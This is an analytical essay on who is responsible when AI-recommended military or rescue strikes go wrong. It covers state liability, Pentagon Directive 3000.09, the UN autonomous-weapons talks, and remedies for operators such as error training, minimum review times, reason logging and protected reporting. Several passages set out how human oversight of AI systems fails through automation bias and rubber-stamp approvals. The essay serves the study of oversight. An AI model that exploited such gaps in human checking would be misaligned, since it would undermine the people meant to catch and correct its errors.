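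A mistake similar to the one at Minab happened in 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still showed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

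The committee's reasoning protects anyone who reasonably relies on someone else's work. This is fair to a bomber crew, which cannot check an address from the air, but in a long chain nearly everyone relies on someone else. If the defence succeeds for each person, nobody is criminally liable, even though the organisation as a whole was careless.

National law can go further. Under American military law, for example, neglecting a duty is an offence even without intent, so a court martial could try an officer who skipped a required check. Armies can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts. Such penalties suit carelessness better than a war crimes trial does, but they leave the decision to the organisation whose procedures may have caused the error.

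### What the state owes

A state can break international law even when no individual commits a crime. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The state must then stop the breach and make full reparation, for instance by paying compensation. Holding the state responsible doesn't require proving what an operator was thinking or identifying which official should have noticed a mistake.

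To be held responsible, a state must still have broken a rule. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a state that did so but was deceived may not have broken any. A court would examine how the whole system worked, including whether staff had recent images, whether thirty seconds was long enough and whether anyone had tested the drones near hospitals. These questions concern the people who designed the process, and a trial of the operator might never examine their conduct.

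Enforcement is weak because states are usually immune from claims in each other's courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. States often pay compensation without admitting liability. The United States paid China $28 million for the damaged embassy, and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In 1996 it agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner.

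Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who blames the Pentagon's targeting process for Minab, proposed a remedy in a 2016 article, *War Torts*. A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation. Crootof argued that states should pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted with criminal intent, as companies do for harm from some dangerous activities. That would compensate the clinic's patients and give the state a reason to buy safer machines, but it would do less for anyone who thinks justice requires a guilty person.

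### What the Pentagon asks of commanders and operators

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition.

The 2023 edition mainly requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must train commanders and operators to understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The weapon's controls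 must be understandable, show its status and provide clear ways to switch its autonomous functions on and off.

The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. This rule settles the jammed-radio dispute in favour of stopping, at least for attacks. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them.

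The word "appropriate" gives commanders flexibility, since a missile defence crew and a drone team hunting for headquarters need different kinds of judgement. It also makes the standard hard to break. After a bad strike, a commander can argue that the level of judgement seemed appropriate at the time, and an inquiry would have to decide what more a reasonable commander would have done.

The larger limitation is that the directive defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without further intervention, which excludes software that recommends a target to a human. The drones in the clinic case wait for approval, so they do not meet the definition, and planning software such as Maven is not a weapon at all. The most demanding reviews therefore apply to machines that act alone, and may not cover a machine whose operator approves whatever it recommends.

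### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), went further into chains of command than the American directive.

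That draft stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under it, states should operate these weapons "under a responsible chain of command and control" and have a human assess the legal obligations. They should also ensure that those responsible can anticipate the effects, and that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a human. Other paragraphs covered understandable controls, training, automation bias and internal investigations.

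That principle is a reply to the claim that a commander can blame the drone, but not to Matthias's argument, since he did not think the machine was responsible either. A government can promise that accountability will stay with humans and still run a system in which no human knew enough to deserve blame. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle but insisted that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, while the draft used the looser phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

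According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 after further changes. In a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the agreed elements still covered human control, responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no need for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how humans would control its weapons. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text good enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

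The review conference in November did not begin those negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was sufficient.

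Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and bases part of the account on what delegates reportedly said in closed meetings. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone.

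The conference ended on 21 November and gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

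Even a binding treaty might change little for operators who approve a machine's recommendations. The December draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator", and its measures against automation bias applied only to those weapons. A state could avoid such rules by having someone press a button, no matter how little that person knew.

### The operator who followed the drones in good faith

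By Devitt's conditions, the operator in the clinic case is not morally to blame for the twelve deaths. The operator was able and free to cancel the strike, but did not know that the building was a clinic and had no reasonable way to find out in thirty seconds. This is true however much the operator's actions contributed to the deaths.

The operator still has to account for the decision, and an honest explanation could reveal the problem with ambulance radios or a fault of their own. If they had approved 300 recommendations without opening the camera feed, they would be to blame for not knowing what it showed. Having acted in good faith is a weaker excuse for habitually not looking than for a mistaken belief about the target.

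The operator probably committed no war crime in law, because they did not intend to attack a clinic. The drones' recommendation is evidence of what the operator believed. But it is not an order, so the operator could not use the separate and very limited defence for soldiers who obey a superior. If the operator had seen a red cross on the roof in the camera feed, the recommendation would protect them very little.

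Whether the commander is to blame depends on what the tests had revealed. If the drones had performed well near hospitals, the commander may have taken a reasonable risk, and the clinic case would be close to a true responsibility gap. If engineers had warned about ambulance radios and the commander kept the thirty-second limit anyway, the commander is to blame for recklessness, though Article 28 would still not apply because the operator committed no crime. The victims' best legal claim would be against the state, for failing to take feasible precautions.

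If a second strike hit a clinic a week later, after the first had been reported, the commander could no longer call the error unforeseeable. An operator who had read the report would also have reason to ask whose radio traffic it was.

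## Which arrangements help operators decide well?

After a first mistaken strike on a clinic, a report about ambulance radios could help the next operator only if someone dared to write it and the operator read it and had time to ask whose radio signal had been detected. Most proposed remedies aim to meet one of these conditions. Training with machine errors has the best evidence, because experimenters have counted the mistakes people made afterwards. Minimum review times have the next best, drawn from research into other tasks, followed by recorded reasons and then protected reporting. The case for using tables of roles and interviews about responsibility with human operators is almost entirely theoretical.

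### Training with machine errors

Operators practise with a machine that is sometimes wrong, so they learn the signs of its mistakes and get used to overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases where the trainers know the machine's answer is wrong.

The students in Skitka's study obeyed fewer wrong instructions when they had been taught about automation errors as well as told to verify. Experiencing an error may work better than hearing about one. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people supervised a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during practice later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. The group was too small to show how many wrong decisions the extra checking prevents.

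The effect may also wear off. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which aids that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, until they missed even obvious errors. A single course before deployment would not prevent this, so Spatola wants organisations to test whether people can still spot failures after long use.

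Training can also make operators too suspicious. Suppose half of the 1,000 recommendations in a course are wrong, and a trainee overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The trainee makes 400 good overrides and 50 bad ones. In service, only 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. An operator who overrides at the same rates now makes 40 good overrides and 95 bad ones, and would do better to obey every time if overriding a right recommendation does as much harm as obeying a wrong one. Courses need many wrong recommendations to give trainees practice, but trainers should tell them how rare errors are in service and score both good and bad overrides.

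Teaching operators a system's particular weaknesses helps them decide well. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An operator who has practised on snowy images knows when to check its output more carefully. The US Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would require training in how to question, override or disengage military AI, but none of the proposals that Just Security reviewed explains what effective training involves.

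### Enough time and information

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would let commanders waive the rule and would exempt urgent defences, such as systems that intercept incoming rockets.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* takes the figure mainly from studies of drivers who resume control of automated cars. Drivers needed at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the road, and their understanding kept improving until about seven. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it harder to identify forces in combat. But those delays left people with old information rather than giving them longer to think about current information.

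Recognising a clinic also takes longer than recognising a bend in the road. The Israeli officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, which is four times ARI's five-second minimum. An operator could approve 720 strikes an hour and still meet that minimum. ARI also says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the Tornado shootdown, whereas the British inquiry said the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the case supports better information and training more than a five-second rule.

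A useful minimum would depend on what the operator has to check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers must notice the relevant information and interpret it correctly, as well as have access to it. For the clinic, an approval might count only if the operator had a recent image and the drones' best estimate of who was transmitting. Software could confirm that the operator opened both, but not that they thought about them.

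People can decide better when they have to wait for advice or commit to an answer before seeing it. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. No lives were at stake in the experiment, and an operator in a rescue might resent the delay more.

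Limits on approvals per hour address workload. If a proper check takes three minutes, one operator can check at most 20 requests an hour. If the drones send 60, a commander who respects the limit must find two more operators, choose the 20 most important requests or openly abandon the check. Without a limit, one operator can approve all 60 by spending a minute on each, and the log will still record a human approval for every request.

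The drawback is delay, during which people trapped under rubble could die or an enemy whose machines operate without such delays could gain an advantage. Commanders would also be most tempted to waive a limit when operators were busiest and needed it most. Recording who waived it would at least make that commander accountable for the faster pace. According to Just Security, the American bills do not specify how much time and information an operator needs, or address the pace of AI-assisted campaigns.

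### Reasons for following as well as overriding

Many organisations ask for an explanation only when someone disagrees with the machine. Judges in Kentucky had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation to release a defendant. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, staff needed a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override certain high scores. Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this arrangement still needed evaluating.

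Such a rule makes following the easy option. Call the trouble of explaining an override *a* and the trouble of explaining why one followed the machine *b*. Adding them to the earlier calculation of blame, an operator who wants the least trouble overrides when

p × V + a < (1 − p) × F + b, or equivalently p < (F + b − a) ÷ (F + V),

where p is the chance that the machine is right, F is the blame for wrongly following it and V is the blame for wrongly overriding it. Let F and V both be 10, and let an explanation cost 4. If only overrides need one, the threshold is (10 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.3. At the school with the hot metal roof, where the drones have a 0.4 chance of being right, the operator follows them. If both choices need an explanation, *a* and *b* cancel out, the threshold returns to 0.5 and the operator overrides.

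*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording operators' reasons for agreeing with recommendations as well as for overriding them, and auditing a sample of the agreements to check whether operators are approving automatically. The sample is necessary because if an operator follows 95 of 100 recommendations, a reviewer who reads only the five overrides will miss any careless approvals.

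The evidence is indirect. Having to justify decisions reduced errors in the 2000 flight experiment but hardly changed how much the recruiters checked. Neither experiment compared requiring reasons for every decision with requiring them only for overrides, so the case for treating the two choices equally depends on the calculation and on experience with one-sided rules.

Operators could defeat the rule by typing "agree with system" every time, so the form should require them to state what they checked apart from the recommendation. When they have only seconds to act, they could record a few spoken words in the mission log. Longo wants such logs to preserve the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome, which would help an investigator see that an operator had noticed the sunlit roof.

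### Protecting people who report honest errors

An operator who nearly sent a crew to the wrong building may be the only person who knows about it. Punishing operators who report near misses therefore mainly teaches them to keep quiet, and others never learn what went wrong. Protected reporting is a promise not to punish operators for honest mistakes they report.

In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without penalty. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an aviation industry guide, reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the new system. Reported cases of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. These increases almost certainly reflect greater openness rather than more dangerous flying, but they do not show that controllers made better decisions afterwards.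 Whether decisions improve depends on whether someone reads the reports and fixes the problems they describe.

If reporting a violation always cancelled the penalty, an operator could skip the camera check all week and avoid punishment by reporting it on Friday. Denmark therefore withheld protection in cases of accidents, sabotage and negligence due to substance abuse, and required reports within 72 hours. Longo suggests that reviewers separate three kinds of failure: overload or lack of competence, culpable breaches of the rules, and reasonable disagreement about what the rules should be. A tired operator needs rest or training, one who never opened the camera feed may deserve a penalty, and a disagreement might show that the rule is wrong.

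Operators still have to report a failure before they know how a reviewer will classify it. If the commander who set the thirty-second limit is also the reviewer, it may be convenient to call the failure negligence. An independent reviewer would make the promise more believable.

The promise is much harder to keep when people have died. After American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general, with measures ranging from retraining to removal from command. Devitt says that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the technical and human systems behind the attack, and that Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, never learned who was ultimately responsible. Protecting the people involved from punishment could have made them more candid, but the families of the 42 people killed would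 have had to accept that candour in place of punishment. The arrangement is easier to defend for near misses, which are also more common.

The Senate's defence bill would create a repository for failures of military AI. Just Security observes that few of the proposals behind it require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a machine. Operators would have the most reason to hide these failures.

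### Matching responsibility to ability

Longo proposes that organisations write down who is responsible for what, in proportion to each person's real ability and authority. For a drone swarm, Longo's example looks roughly like this:

| Role | Main responsibility | How the person or body answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show how uncertain the data are, in a form people can use | Design reviews, tests and technical audits |
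| Operator | Watch the swarm, interpret its output and decide when to intervene | Mission logs and after-action reviews |
| Mission commander | Set lawful aims and acceptable risks, and authorise the mission | Authorisation procedures and debriefs |
| Organisation | Provide procedures, training and continuing evaluation | Compliance reviews and audits |

The table has no column for ability or authority. This omission matters in the rescue because someone could use the table to assign the operator a duty to intervene without noticing that the operator has no time to do so.

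At first, the rescue service's only written rule makes the operator responsible for checking every recommendation. The engineers know that hot metal roofs mislead the heat sensor, but nobody is assigned to tell the operators. The screen shows the school, a score of 87% and a thirty-second countdown. The operator has no authority to delay the crew and lets the countdown finish, and the crew digs in the wrong place.

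The commander then fills in Longo's table and adds what each person can know and do. The operator's row shows a duty to check the heat reading but no way to do so. The engineers therefore become responsible for marking hot roofs on the screen and showing there that only 8 of 20 such recommendations were right. The commander authorizes the operator to hold the crew for two minutes without asking, and agrees to answer for the resulting delays.

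Next time, the screen marks the hot roof. The operator holds the crew, hears a neighbour on the radio describing knocking under the market, and sends them there. An operator who always overrode the drones for a hot roof would be right 12 times in 20 instead of 8, with up to 40 minutes' delay across the 20 rescues. The improvement comes from the warning and the power to wait. The table is useful because filling it in showed that the operator had lacked both the first time.

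Gaube and colleagues applied a more detailed template, on paper only, to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that each of the two official overseers would leave the checking to the other. They did not measure whether the template improved anyone's decisions. The closest experimental support comes from the teams of AI agents that did better with a named safety lead.

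A table can also make a bad arrangement official. A bill from US Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to be accountable for each use of force or each class of uses. Naming a commander establishes whom to question afterwards, but a commander who receives hundreds of targets an hour may have no more chance to judge them than the operator did.

### Asking operators when they felt responsible

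Devitt proposes finding the weak points in a chain of command by interviewing the people in it. The interviews would use the critical decision method, an established technique in which someone goes back through a difficult decision step by step. Devitt adds questions, called CDM-R probes, about responsibility, agency and autonomy, and capability.

Interviewers ask operators when they felt responsible and when they stopped, and how they worked out which person or system was responsible at each point. They also ask when operators felt free to use their own judgement, and "At what decision points did you not feel capable?" Devitt wants researchers to combine the answers with tests of what operators understood about the situation, preferably before an army deploys the system.

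A rescue operator might say that they felt responsible until the countdown appeared, then felt that the drones had decided. Another might say that they felt responsible throughout but could not interpret the heat score. The first answer suggests changing the countdown, and the second suggests improving the training or the display. A record showing only that both operators followed the drones would not distinguish the two problems.

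Devitt presents the probes as a proposal and says researchers need to learn more about how operators experience responsibility. There is no evidence yet that using the probes improves decisions. Feeling responsible may also be a poor predictor of how well people decide, since the Belgian cadets felt much less responsible when a machine advised them but chose about as well. Operators may be less frank if their commander will read the answers, so the interviews would need protections like those for error reports.

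### Can human oversight make things worse?

All these remedies assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes if conditions improve. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence suggests they do badly. Second, the promise of human review helps agencies justify using faulty or controversial systems and shifts blame for failures to the reviewers. Green accepts that training reduces automation bias, but says it does not eliminate it.

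On this argument, a rescue service might refuse to let drones act alone if they were wrong one time in five, yet buy them because an operator will check their decisions. If the operator catches few of the errors, the service has accepted drones it would otherwise have rejected, and it can blame the operator when the drones fail.

Recent trials give Green's first point some support. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. The assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically unreliable 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The questions were unusually hard,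 so operators with clearer evidence might do better.

Better displays do not necessarily make operators more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that does tasks on a computer. A new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge an AI system that is usually right, and also found this difficult.

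The best counterevidence comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused the county's algorithm to miscalculate some scores. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how staff had responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These experienced workers had their own information about each family to check the score against. Green cites this evidence too, so the disagreement is partly about how common such conditions are.

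Gaube and colleagues agree that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, but think organisations can specify the conditions for good oversight. They want others to monitor the system over weeks and across many cases, so that the operator is not the only safeguard. Removing people also has risks. Longo cites 2025 experiments on triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. The experiments suggest that people stay more engaged and follow ethical rules better when a machine advises them or takes on delegated tasks than when it sorts casualties by itself.

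Laboratory evidence can make human oversight look better or worse than it is on the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work in the field is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Few researchers have watched experienced people oversee machines in their ordinary jobs. These people may know more than a study's volunteers, but they also have a queue of cases and a manager waiting.

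Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then have a chance to review and approve the decision. An army would keep much of the evidence secret, but independent testers with security clearance could examine it.

A rescue service could run such a test in a few days by giving the same past emergencies to operators without drones, to the drones alone, and to operators supervising the drones under the time limit of a real emergency. If operators supervising the drones made no better decisions than the drones alone, the service could not count the operator's approval as a safeguard and would have to decide whether the drones were good enough without it.
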